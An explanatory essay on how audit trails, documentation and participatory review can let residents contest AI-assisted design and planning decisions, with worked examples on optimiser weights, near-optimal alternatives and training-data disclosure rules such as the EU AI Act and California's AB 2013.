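# Contestable audit trails for AI-driven design decisions: what documentation and participatory review can and cannot guarantee

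## What automated design systems decide, and what it means to contest a decision

An automated design system is software that generates, ranks, selects or assesses designs, whether or not a person approves the result. The design may be a building, a street, a bus timetable or the layout of a public service. Architects, planners and city agencies use such software because it can compare far more options than a team could draw by hand. The designs affect people who had no part in choosing them, such as the tenants of the building or the pupils on the bus. One proposed safeguard is an audit trail, which is a dated record of inputs, settings, versions, outputs and human actions that someone could later use to reconstruct the decision. It is meant to help the people who live with a design examine it and get it changed where it is wrong or unjustified.

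### Three kinds of system

An optimiser searches a large set of possible designs for the one with the best score. In his 1971 lecture *On the Planning Crisis*, the Berkeley design theorist Horst Rittel split this procedure into four steps. The analyst defines the possible solutions, then the constraints that exclude some of them, then a measure of effectiveness, and the search comes last. The measure is now usually called the objective function, the formula an optimiser uses to score candidate designs. A school district might use an optimiser to search for the start times that need the fewest buses, much as Boston's public schools did in 2017. People would decide what counts as a good timetable before the software searched for one.

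A generative model draws new plans or pictures after training on many existing ones. A planner might ask for a street with wider pavements and more trees and get a dozen images back in a minute. Two early examples, MasterplanGAN and Urban-GAN, produce layouts that resemble masterplans, according to *Generative AI for urban planning* (2026). Newer diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, can also draw floor plans and façades. Architects use them mostly at the schematic stage, when a project is still a sketch, according to *Virtual Urbanism* (2026). Planners work from stated objectives and constraints, but *Generative AI for urban planning* finds that the controls on these models are mostly generic and poorly suited to land-use planning. If a resident asks why an image has no benches, it may turn out that nobody decided to leave them out.

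An assessment tool gives a score or verdict on someone else's design. If a building code requires corridors to be at least 1.2 metres wide and an architect submits a floor plan with a 1.1-metre corridor, the tool flags it. That verdict is either right or wrong, and measuring the corridor on the plan will show which. A score for how "welcoming" the same corridor will feel can't be checked this way, though it may appear on the same screen in the same format.

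Commercial products mix these functions. Design software now tests site configurations, analyses zoning capacity and models construction costs, as Common Edge's *Liability, Risk, and the Myth of Algorithmic Neutrality* describes, while contracts, permits and professional insurance still assume that some person can answer for the building. Pisu and Carta (2024), in *Architectural AI*, call the relationship between designers and computers "amorphous and non-hierarchical", a constant feedback loop in which the project becomes a collective work. These descriptions can both be true, and together they make a fair case for logging human actions as well as machine outputs, because without a log it may be impossible to tell whether the person liable for a choice actually made it.

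### Recording, explaining, auditing, contesting

The terms for these safeguards overlap in ordinary use, so an example helps to separate them. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, Mushkani (2026) imagines a borough that must decide which pavements and intersections to rebuild first for people with mobility impairments, carers with strollers and older residents. The project team commissions a model that scores every street for ease of access and comfort, and uses a generative model to draw possible redesigns for public consultation. We can add to this example a wheelchair user whose street scores well, and so drops down the list, although she cannot get over the kerb at the corner.

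Documentation is a written description of a system or dataset as a whole. A model card describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset, including how its makers collected and maintain it. The wheelchair user could not learn from either why her street scored as it did in March. She would need the audit trail for that decision, which records the photographs used, the model version, the score and what the official did with it. An explanation turns some of this record into reasons a person can follow, for instance that the photographs showed a smooth pavement and missed the kerb.

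An audit tests the system against a standard. An auditor might measure fifty streets with a tape and compare the measurements with the system's scores. Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that audits algorithms, observes that most proposals for external audits give roles only to auditors and developers, not to the affected communities. In a participatory audit, those communities do the testing themselves, against standards they choose, with or without the owner's cooperation. Participatory review requires that cooperation because the owner must let affected people examine a system or a design before or during its use.

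To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong or unjustified before someone who has the power to change it. If the wheelchair user writes to the software vendor, or speaks at a consultation after the council has approved the list, she has complained but has not contested the decision in this sense, because she has not challenged it before anyone who can change it. Her complaint may still have a large effect, for example through coverage in the local paper.

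### Why a street is not like a loan

Much of the research on challenging algorithms has concerned decisions about one person. When a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, the applicant can point to a wrong income figure or ask what would have changed the result. Researchers on "algorithmic recourse" answer that question by calculating the smallest feasible change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. The bank also eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Little of this applies to decisions about the design of a street.

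A design affects many people at once. A wheelchair user cannot get a different pavement by editing her own data, and moving a bus stop closer to her door moves it away from someone else's. Mushkani's thesis argues that maps, scores and generated redesigns affect publics collectively even when they target no identifiable individual. An appeal procedure built for one applicant and one file does not obviously include the neighbours who would lose out if her appeal succeeded.

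There is also usually no true answer to compare the decision with. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that solutions to planning problems are good or bad rather than true or false. Many parties are equally entitled to judge a plan, but their interests and values differ, and none has the authority to set a rule for correctness. Suppose a new timetable shortens the journeys of 900 pupils by ten minutes each and lengthens those of another 100 by forty minutes each. An optimiser working correctly would adopt it if set to minimise total travel time, because the net saving is 5,000 minutes, but would keep the old timetable if set to minimise the largest loss to any pupil.

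Local Intersectional Visual Spaces (LIVS), a project in Montréal, collected residents' preferences between generated images of public space and used them to tune an image generator. Residents later compared the tuned model's images with the original's. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 the original, and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, treats a neutral vote as evidence that the criterion depends on context or that an image cannot settle the matter. That is plausible, but a neutral vote can also mean that the two images looked much alike, so the neutral count is not a reliable measure of contested values.

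The other project, Street Review, scores existing streets rather than submitted designs. Twelve people rated 20 streets from photographs, and they agreed less about inclusivity than about qualities that are easier to see. A model trained on 120 rated images predicted ratings for images outside its training set with an R² of 0.89, accounting for 89% of the variation in the scores. The team then applied it to about 45,000 street images. The high R² measures how closely the model reproduces the twelve people's ratings, and Mushkani acknowledges that it cannot show whether those ratings were right.

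Although a plan as a whole is neither true nor false, as Rittel and Webber claim, it may still rest on clear factual errors, such as a pupil count from the wrong year or a kerb missed in the photographs. A challenger can dispute such errors much as the loan applicant disputes the income figure. But to contest the choice of goals, the challenger has to argue that the choice was unjustified.

Decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Rittel and Webber observed that nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Large public works are effectively irreversible, and trying to undo one creates a new planning problem. A timetable is easier to withdraw than a building, at least until families have arranged jobs and childcare around it. So the timing of a record's release matters about as much as its contents. A complete audit trail released after a building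 opens may help to assign blame or improve the next project, but it comes too late to change that building's design.

### Five links between a record and a changed design

For an audit trail to alter a design, five things have to happen. Someone must record the decision, and the record must reach the people affected in time. One of them, or a group, must bring a challenge, and a person or body with authority must review it. The design, or the use of the system, must then change as a result. Each step can fail even if the others work.

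The borough might keep a flawless log but withhold it because the vendor's contract makes it confidential, or it might publish everything in a form that no resident can use. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand it and act on it. They find that most work on explaining AI is technical, covers little beyond the inside of the model, and is disconnected from any possibility of making a change. A well-made explanation can therefore inform the wheelchair user without giving her any way to change the decision.

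A challenge can fail for reasons that have little to do with records. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* gives three conditions for public contestability: people need the capability to organise, power has to be separated among institutions, and there must be access to alternative and independent information. An audit trail contributes only a little to the third, because the system's owner usually writes it. Without some separation of powers, the office that bought the software may also judge complaints about it. A reviewer may also accept a challenge in full, but only after the contractor has poured the concrete and the design is hard to change.

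A crowd at a council meeting can also stop a scheme without anyone having opened a log. A design change that follows a protest is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the audit trail had any effect.

### From argumentative planning to the Right to AI

The idea that planners should expose their reasoning is older than automated design systems. In his 1971 lecture, Rittel described planning as an argumentative process in which participants raise issues, take positions and gather arguments for and against each one. His case for keeping track of the argument is also a good case for an audit trail. At every step, he said, the planner makes a judgement about what ought to be that no professional expertise can justify, and nobody who sees only the finished plan can work out which judgements went into it.

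Even a constraint that looks like a plain fact can hide a decision. Rittel's example was a company that trucks prefabricated building parts and takes the lowest underpass in its area as the limit on their height. The company could pay to raise the underpass, or fly the parts over it by helicopter. By treating the height as given, it has decided to leave the underpass alone. Rittel expected openness about such decisions only to help people understand one another's grounds and perhaps agree a little more often. Later work on design rationale, the recorded reasons behind a design, grew from these ideas.

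Researchers on algorithmic accountability reached a similar conclusion out of concern about how public agencies were using software to make decisions about people. Mushkani's thesis traces part of this history. In 2018 Reisman and colleagues proposed that agencies assess an algorithmic system before acquiring it, notify the public, invite comments and publish the assessment. Model cards and datasheets followed. The thesis also discusses a warning by the accounting scholar Michael Power that checking can become a ritual, in which people complete the form instead of judging what it describes. In response, it proposes tying every document to a named authority, an event that triggers review, and a remedy.

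*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) joins these two histories. It argues that people whose lives AI systems shape should help set the systems' objectives, data practices and acceptable risks. It draws on the French theorist Henri Lefebvre's 1968 "Right to the City", which held that residents should shape urban life together, and on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. In this account, rights to an explanation or to contest a decision mostly let individuals clarify or correct an output, while the Right to AI is meant to give people power over what the system is for.

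Mushkani's 2026 paper and the thesis turn this broad claim into a set of minimum procedures for AI in public space. Four of them bear directly on audit trails:

- Residents receive notice when a system materially affects a decision about public space, including what data it uses, its known limits and what it may and may not decide.
- They can read the documentation, including memos that record how officials chose the objectives and thresholds.
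- They have standing to contest both an output, such as a map that stigmatises a neighbourhood, and a use that goes beyond the approved purpose.
- Recourse can lead the city to reconsider, pause, revise or decommission the system.

The thesis adds prohibitions, including a ban on buying any system the city cannot inspect. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) makes a related proposal, a Participation Ledger that records participation itself.

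Residents' power would depend on the stage of the project. Under Mushkani's scheme, a standing panel, which he calls a deliberative cell, could block a project while the city is still defining the project's purpose. Once a pilot is running, the panel could recommend suspension but not order it, so it would have less power when harm is most likely to show. The remedies also apply mainly to the AI system. Even if the borough switches off its scoring model, the wheelchair user won't get her kerb lowered until the borough reopens the list of streets.

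Evidence on how this works in practice is scarce. The Montréal studies tested ways of gathering and modelling residents' judgements, while the thesis's walk-through of a municipal purchase is an illustration, not based on a real challenge by a resident. Published work on audit trails for design tools consists mostly of proposals, and trials in software that planning offices or architecture firms rely on daily are hard to find. Most of what is known about disclosure, challenge and review comes from other public algorithms, such as those that decide benefits or issue parking fines. Those decisions usually concern one person, and errors in them are easier to prove, so a procedure's success there is weak evidence that it would work for a street design.

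## Recording the goals, weights and rejected alternatives behind a design

A housing association that wants to build beside an existing estate might use an optimiser to arrange the blocks. If a neighbour later asks why the new buildings shade her courtyard, she can't find the reason from the drawing alone, because it may lie in a limit, a definition or a number that somebody typed in months earlier.

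### From variables to the final pick

The variables are the features that the software may change, such as the position, height and orientation of each block. Everything else stays fixed, so the software cannot move the access road unless it is a variable. Architects already use such tools on large buildings. According to Pisu and Carta, the architects of One Vanderbilt, a New York skyscraper, used several algorithmic models, including an optimiser with more than one goal, to work out the tower's orientation and overall shape.

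The software handles a legal height limit and a manager's preference for four storeys in the same way once someone has entered both as constraints. In *The Urban Professional in the Age of AI*, a collection of essays on planning practice, Deelstra (2026) recommends a "constraint map" that separates constraints set by law from those set by a contract, a budget or the organisation's own taste. Missing constraints matter too. If the association promised residents a courtyard three years ago and nobody entered the promise, a layout may score well because it puts buildings where the courtyard should be.

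Each measure in the objective function needs a definition. Homes are easy to count, but "adequate sun" could mean two hours of direct light in a living room on 21 March, or three hours, or light in any room, and each definition would give a different percentage for the same building. The software then puts the measures on a common scale (normalisation) and combines them using weights that set how much each one counts.

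The record also needs to cover the search for a design. For some problems, a solver can prove that it has found the best score. But a school district timetable like Boston's, or a site with many possible layouts, usually has too many combinations to check one by one. The software may then use a shortcut such as a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the better designs. These methods make random choices that depend on a starting number, called the random seed, so a different seed may lead to a different design. An analyst could run twenty seeds and present the result she liked best, so a record of the winning run alone is not enough.

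Finally, the software produces a shortlist and a person picks from it, often making changes. The table lists the minimum record for each step, with entries from the invented housing project.

| Step | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Features the software could change, their ranges, and the main features held fixed | Four blocks of 3 to 7 storeys, any angle; access road fixed |
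| Constraints | Each limit, its source, and who could lift it | Height limit from the local plan; courtyard promised to residents |
| Measures | Definition, unit, data and method of calculation | Two hours of sun in a living room on 21 March |
| Normalisation | Both ends of each scale and the reason for them | 95 to 120 homes, the lowest and highest candidates |
| Weights and formula | Values, who set them and when, other values tried, and how the scores combine | 0.45 on homes, set by the project board; weighted sum |
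| Search | Software version, method, stopping rule, seed, and all runs | Genetic algorithm, 5,000 designs per run, six seeds |
| Shortlist | The cut-off rule, and the scores of designs below it | Three layouts kept, 40 rejected |
| Human pick | Who chose, why, and later edits | Layout C; architect moved one block by four metres |

Anyone who later wants to replay (rerun) the search will need nearly all of these entries. The neighbour may find the middle rows more useful, because small choices there can change which design wins.

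### How a losing layout can change the winner

Suppose the shortlist has three layouts. A has 120 homes, and 60% of them get adequate sun. B has 108 homes and 72%. C has 95 homes and 90%. The software scales each measure so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1. B has 13 more homes than C, within a spread of 25, so its scaled score for homes is 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52. For sun it is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40. With w as the weight on homes, the total is:

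score = w × (scaled homes) + (1 − w) × (scaled sun)

| Layout | Homes | Adequate sun | Scaled homes | Scaled sun | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.00 | **0.600** | 0.400 |
| B | 108 | 72% | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.472 | 0.448 |
| C | 95 | 90% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.400 | **0.600** |

A wins when homes have a weight of 0.6, and C wins at 0.4. B never wins at any weight. If w is the weight on homes, A scores w, B scores 0.4 + 0.12w and C scores 1 − w, so B beats A only when w is below about 0.455 and beats C only when w is above about 0.536.

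A weighted sum will never rank B first, because B falls slightly short of a straight line between A and C. A blend of A and C with 108 homes would give 74.4% of them adequate sun, compared with 72% in B. Nobody can build that blend, though, and B may well be the layout that a divided meeting would accept.

When w is 0.45, C wins with 0.55, ahead of B on 0.454 and A on 0.45. Then someone adds a fourth layout, D, with 130 homes and adequate sun in only 30% of them. D comes last, but it stretches both scales, so that homes now run from 95 to 130 and sun from 30% to 90%. A's score rises to 0.596 while C's stays at 0.55, so A now wins, even though the weight and the designs of A and C haven't changed.

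Adding D changed how much sun the formula treated as equal in value to one home. With three layouts, an extra home was worth 0.98 percentage points of sun; with D on the list, it was worth 1.40. A has 25 more homes than C but 30 points less sun, a loss of 1.2 points per extra home, so C scored higher than A before D was added and lower afterwards. Someone who read only the weights in the log would not see why B could never win or how D changed the result.

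The association could prevent D's effect by fixing the ends of each scale before the search, for instance at 80 and 140 homes and at 0% and 100% sun. But the choice of ends also sets a rate of exchange between homes and sun. With these ends and the same weight of 0.45, a home would be worth 1.36 points of sun, and A would win even without D. It would help to record this rate, because residents can argue about whether one more home is worth 1.4 points of sun much more easily than they can argue about a weight of 0.45.

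The formula for combining scores also matters. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed people with a stake in the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a large German campus. Most of them rejected the weighted sum's implication that a very good result on one goal can make up for a very bad one on another. The team therefore used a weighted power mean, which raises each scaled score to a power γ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to 1/γ. When γ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values penalise a poor score on any single goal more heavily.

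The team's main setting was γ = 0.2. With that setting, B wins among the three layouts at every weight from about 0.16 to 0.87. This reversal comes partly from the scaling, which gives A and C a zero on their weaker measure although neither's actual value is close to zero. The record therefore needs to include the ends of the scale, the weights and the formula, because none of them has a clear meaning without the other two.

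### The Pareto front, and what it misses

A team can also compare designs without choosing weights. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front. A, B, C and D are all on it, because moving from any one to another gains homes and loses sun, or the reverse. A layout E with 100 homes and 70% sun would not be on it, because B has more homes and more sun.

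If the association published the front, residents would see B, which a list of winners at different weights would omit. They would also see that the choice between A and C depends on priorities. Deelstra calls a weighting framework "a political document written in numerical form" and wants the weights stated openly, along with the name of whoever assessed any criterion such as political feasibility.

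Public planners have used optimisers with several goals for almost half a century. *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan* (1979) describes one that planners in Du Page County, Illinois, used to prepare a land-use plan accepted by 31 of the county's 32 municipalities. The paper estimates that the communities' own plan would have cost $414 million more in development and energy. But the county had also halved the area that the communities wanted for land uses that bring in large net tax revenues. A municipality that wanted to dispute the comparison would need to know whether the lost revenue was included.

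A Pareto front covers only the goals in the model. Brill (1979) pointed out in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that when a model omits important goals, the best plan may be among those the analysis classes as inferior. Suppose layout E keeps a row of old trees that the other layouts cut down, but is worse than B on both homes and sun. An analyst would discard E, so a resident who cares about the trees would never see it, even though she might prefer it to anything on the front. Brill concluded that planners should use optimisers to generate alternatives and provoke ideas rather than to find "the answer".

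### Near-optimal alternatives

In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) turned this idea into a procedure they named Hop, Skip and Jump. The optimiser first finds the plan with the best score. The analyst then decides how much worse another plan may score, say 10%, and asks the optimiser for a plan within that limit that uses as little as possible of what the first plan used. Each later run avoids, as far as possible, what all the earlier plans used. On a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, the method produced plans that performed well on the modelled goals but had drastically different land-use patterns.

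Plans whose costs are within 10% of the cheapest can still differ widely from it. *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981) describes a small test problem with 15 sources of wastewater and 12 possible sites for treatment plants. The cheapest plan cost $1.917 million a year, and the next two cost $2.076 million and $2.108 million. All three had plants at four sites that the model required. Apart from those, the cheapest plan used sites 8 and 15, while the second used sites 1, 3, 9, 10 and 13.

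Someone living next to site 8 could use that second plan to challenge officials who said the region needed a plant there. She could reply that the region could avoid the site for another $159,000 a year. That alone would not win her case, because people near five other sites would then get a plant they would not otherwise have. But the officials would have to accept that an alternative exists and give reasons for who should bear the burden.

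Later versions of the method write the second step as:

minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*

Here f* is the lowest possible cost, ε is the extra cost allowed (the "slack"), and each xᵢ is the amount of some feature, such as the capacity of a gas boiler. The weights wᵢ only steer the search towards or away from particular features. They do not measure how much anybody values those features, so a record that lists "weights" should specify which kind they are.

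Energy planners use the method widely. One attraction is that near-optimal alternatives may serve goals that nobody can express as a formula, whereas an optimiser with several goals needs a formula for each, as *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) notes. *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality* (Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2022) presents 441 designs for a European energy system without fossil fuels or imported energy, all within 10% of the lowest cost. Some used all the available biofuel and others almost none. Electricity supplied between 4% and 100% of the heat, depending on the design.

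A set of designs like this also shows objectors what their preferences would require. Opponents of biofuel could point to designs that hardly use it, but those designs depend on electric heating and on controlling when people's cars charge. At least 53% of road transport ran on electricity in every design. At most four of the nine features that different groups might want to keep low could be near their lowest values at the same time.

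In the Bochum study, Bergup and colleagues asked people what they wanted before generating the alternatives. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate group, and drew up 11 measures from their answers. For nearly all of these measures, the team identified which technologies raised it and which kept it low, and steered the search in both directions. The slack ranged from 1% to 30%. Including the cheapest design, the search produced 691 alternatives, which the team ranked using weights from a second round of interviews.

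The cheapest design ranked between 50th and 200th for each of the 11 participants in that round (two colleagues who answered jointly count as one). No design was in everyone's top tenth, but every design in any participant's top tenth ran both a deep geothermal plant and heat recovery from the university's data centre at full capacity. A record of only the cheapest design would have omitted both the disagreement and the shared preferences.

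In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) let residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement on Svalbard, explore the alternatives themselves. They computed 56,050 feasible energy systems, which residents could explore using five sliders for wind, solar, imported green fuel, heat storage and hydrogen. Moving one slider adjusted the range of the others so that every combination would still work. The 126 participants, about 5% of the population, chose systems with a median cost 91% above the cheapest. When asked directly how much extra they would accept, participants gave a median answer of 15%.

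That gap makes the choices poor evidence of what residents would pay. The Norwegian government heavily subsidises the settlement, so some residents may have assumed that someone else would pay. Everyone also started from the same arbitrary setting, which may have drawn their answers towards it. The study is better evidence that people can handle the trade-offs. For every measure except the price of heat, participants who called it a priority did better on it, on average, than those who did not. Participants took their questions to the researcher standing next to the screen, and as far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet laid out for them.

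One of the figures on that screen was a "vulnerability" score, which combined four weighted factors: dependence on imports (50%), dependence on weather (20%), backup heat storage (20%) and technical complexity (10%). The factors came from the local energy plan, but Vågerö and colleagues set the weights according to their own view of what mattered most. Because they published the weights, a resident who worries more about weather than about imports can object to them. If they had logged only the final score, she could not have known how the factors were weighted.

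These cases come from energy and wastewater planning, and in none of them did an objector use a near-optimal alternative to overturn an official decision. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject, so a layout optimiser could produce the same kind of set. (Machine learning has a similar phenomenon called predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person.) The same practical difficulties would arise. Whoever sets the slack decides which alternatives count as affordable. The search may also miss designs that would meet the objector's concern, because it samples only a few hundred from an infinite number, so a layout that keeps the trees may exist even if no published one does.

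A large set of alternatives can also be hard to use. Participants in an earlier study of the Bochum campus found them difficult to interpret, and Murray-Rust and colleagues warn that a data release can be so large that nobody can find the items of interest. An objector might get more from the right to request one further run, for the best layout that keeps the trees, than from a file of 691 layouts. That run would produce either a drawing and a price or a finding that no layout within the limits keeps the trees.

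### What a generative model leaves implicit

Much of what happens in a generative model is just as easy to log. For an image generator, the record can include the prompt, any reference picture, the exact model version, the seed, and the sampler, which controls how a diffusion model removes noise. It should also include the number of steps, the setting for how closely the image must follow the prompt, any later retouching, and the rejected images. If a designer generates forty images of streets and shows the public three, the other thirty-seven may be the only evidence of how she chose.

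The prompt is the closest thing to a statement of goals, but prompts vary widely in detail. Deelstra contrasts "make three options for this site" with a request for 450 to 650 dwellings, at least 35% of them affordable, with no loss of a promised courtyard and a cap on public investment. The longer prompt also includes instructions to flag assumptions that nobody has formally approved and to show the constraints before ranking anything. A resident could check a proposal against the longer prompt line by line, but could use the short one only to check the number of options.

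Even a long prompt leaves most of an image unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from patterns it learned in training. If most of the streets in its training pictures have parked cars, it will tend to draw parked cars. There is no weight for parking that an official could read out or a resident could ask to change. Pisu and Carta observe that most experiments with neural networks in architecture use training material from generic sources, such as property listings and the design magazine Dezeen. Property listings show what sellers chose to advertise, which may be a poor guide to what a wheelchair user needs from a hallway.

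Tests can reveal an image generator's tendencies. Someone could keep the seed fixed, change one phrase in the prompt, and compare the two images, or generate a hundred images from one prompt and count how many have benches. These tests can't establish that anyone intended the tendencies. When a team has tuned a generator on people's ratings, as the LIVS project did in Montréal, the ratings and the instructions to the raters record some of the team's goals, so both belong in the audit trail.

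The two kinds of system are increasingly used together. A planner can type a request to an AI assistant, which sets up and runs a conventional feasibility model. If she asks for "a good balance of homes and daylight", the assistant has to turn "balance" into numbers. The record needs to include both her request and the weights and scale endpoints that the assistant passed to the model. Otherwise it will omit the most contestable choice in the process, which the assistant made rather than a person.

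### Options nobody searched and values nobody measured

An association could fill in every row of the table and still be unable to answer some reasonable objections. The most obvious gap is options outside the search. In the Bochum interviews, people suggested using waste heat from a nearby sewage works and building a heat store. The team had no cost or technical data for either, so neither appears in any of the 691 designs. In Longyearbyen, some residents asked for coal, nuclear power or lower energy demand, none of which the sliders offered.

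A record can at least state the reasons for such gaps. The Longyearbyen model left out coal because of Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too large for the town. A resident can dispute both reasons. Deelstra suggests keeping an "option history" that lists what the team tested, what it rejected, and what would have to change for a rejected option to return. This history can't include a layout that nobody thought of, which is a good argument for asking neighbours about the variables before the search rather than showing them the results afterwards.

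The other gap concerns values that were never turned into measures. Several people in Bochum said that the reliability of the energy system was important to them, but the model did not represent it, so it did not affect how any design was rated. Other values have a measure that captures the wrong thing. Deelstra's example is green space. Even an accurate record of its area in square metres for every layout would not show whether teenage girls, older residents or children without gardens can use it.

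A goal with a weight of zero and a missing goal have the same effect on the ranking, but only the first appears in the record. One Bochum participant gave zero weight to a diverse mix of energy sources, explaining that more kinds of equipment would need more staff, and others can answer that argument. When a goal is missing, there may be no argument to answer and nobody who remembers leaving it out. If the housing association never measured sunlight in the neighbour's courtyard, its log will contain no figure for her to correct. She would have to show that the courtyard should have counted, using evidence from outside the log, such as her own photographs of the courtyard at noon.

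## Recording where the training data came from

When an image generator tends to draw parked cars on its streets, the explanation lies in who took the training pictures, who collected them, and which ones were removed before training, not in the prompt or the seed. The record of this origin and history is called the data's provenance. A planner who uses a commercial image generator usually has no way to get it.

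### Datasheets and model cards

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the makers explain why they created the dataset, how they collect, clean and maintain the data, and which uses suit it. They also state whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, how well it represents the whole. For example, if their camera car never entered the alleys, the makers of a set of street photographs would have to say so.

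Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed with model cards in January 2019. A model card lists suitable and unsuitable uses and breaks down test results by group or condition, so a reader could see whether a pedestrian detector works worse at night. Mitchell and her colleagues were more lenient about training data. If a developer could not describe it in detail, they wanted only minimal information, such as how the data were distributed across the relevant groups. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), early documentation work like this helped inspire later disclosure laws.

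Many developers leave large parts of the form empty. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fewer than half the models there had a card, although those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Roughly three-quarters of the cards had something in the section on training, but fewer than a fifth had anything on limitations or on evaluation. The training figure overstates how many cards document the source of the data, because Hugging Face's software can fill in that section with technical settings automatically.

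Even a complete form has a weakness, because developers usually write it after making their decisions about the data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that they turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account in which nothing seems to have been open to dispute. A list of contents also leaves out the reasons for including or excluding data. If a developer dropped all photographs taken after dark, a resident worried about street lighting needs to know both that this happened and why, and the developer is most likely to record the reason accurately on the day of the decision.

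### What developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, on 100 items of information, 20 of which concern data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of just under 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

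IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Midjourney's result matters most for design, because its main product is an image generator. Even a company with a perfect score could leave many sources undisclosed, such as a small archive of wheelchair-accessible buildings, because the questions about sources cover only the five largest of each kind.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers describe the model, the types and rough amounts of data, the sources, and how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal material. They must name large public datasets but can describe private ones in general terms. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small firms can list fewer.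 New models have had to comply since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission gained powers to enforce the rule in August 2026. A resident could check such a summary to see whether a property-listings site was a major source, but could not find out which of the site's photographs the developer kept.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative systems released since 2022, including free ones. Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that developers must publish a "high-level summary" on twelve topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires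 Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law never defines "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. The state would probably have to rely on its general unfair competition law to enforce AB 2013.

The first summaries were correspondingly thin. OpenAI's summary covers its systems as a group and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data that software generated). It dates the start of collection to around 2018. This is too general to explain why a particular OpenAI model draws a plaza without shade.

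xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to stop even this much disclosure, arguing that California's law compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, although he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Legal experts told Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a ruling for xAI could endanger other transparency laws.

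### When the vendor of the base model does not say

A company that sells design software rarely trains a large image model from scratch. It takes a base model from another developer, tunes it on a few thousand plans or renderings, and adds an interface. Under AB 2013, a company that substantially modifies a model, such as by tuning it, counts as a developer and must publish its own summary. But according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a company that builds on someone else's model may be practically unable to verify licences or find out whether the data include personal information.

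So the company might describe its 5,000 floor plans in detail and know almost nothing about the hundreds of millions of pictures behind the base model. Most of what the software draws may come from those pictures. A council that reads only the description of the floor plans could easily conclude that the whole system is well documented.

An open model does not necessarily solve this, because "open" usually means that anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a developer that doesn't depend on selling the model.

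The design company can still record what it doesn't know about the base model. It can log the model's exact version, attach whatever the vendor has published, and list the questions the vendor declined to answer, with dates. (A professional standard for surveyors, discussed later, deals with missing vendor information.) An objector can't use this record to show that the training data contained too few ramps, but she can use it to ask why the council relied on a model when neither the council nor its supplier knew what was in that data.

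### Which data shaped this design?

Even if the vendor published a complete list of sources, a resident would not know which of them led to the parked cars in the drawing of her street. With an optimiser, the analyst can often answer this kind of question by correcting the pupil count, rerunning the search and seeing whether the timetable changes. A generative model, however, has learned from all its pictures at once, and its weights do not record which picture contributed what.

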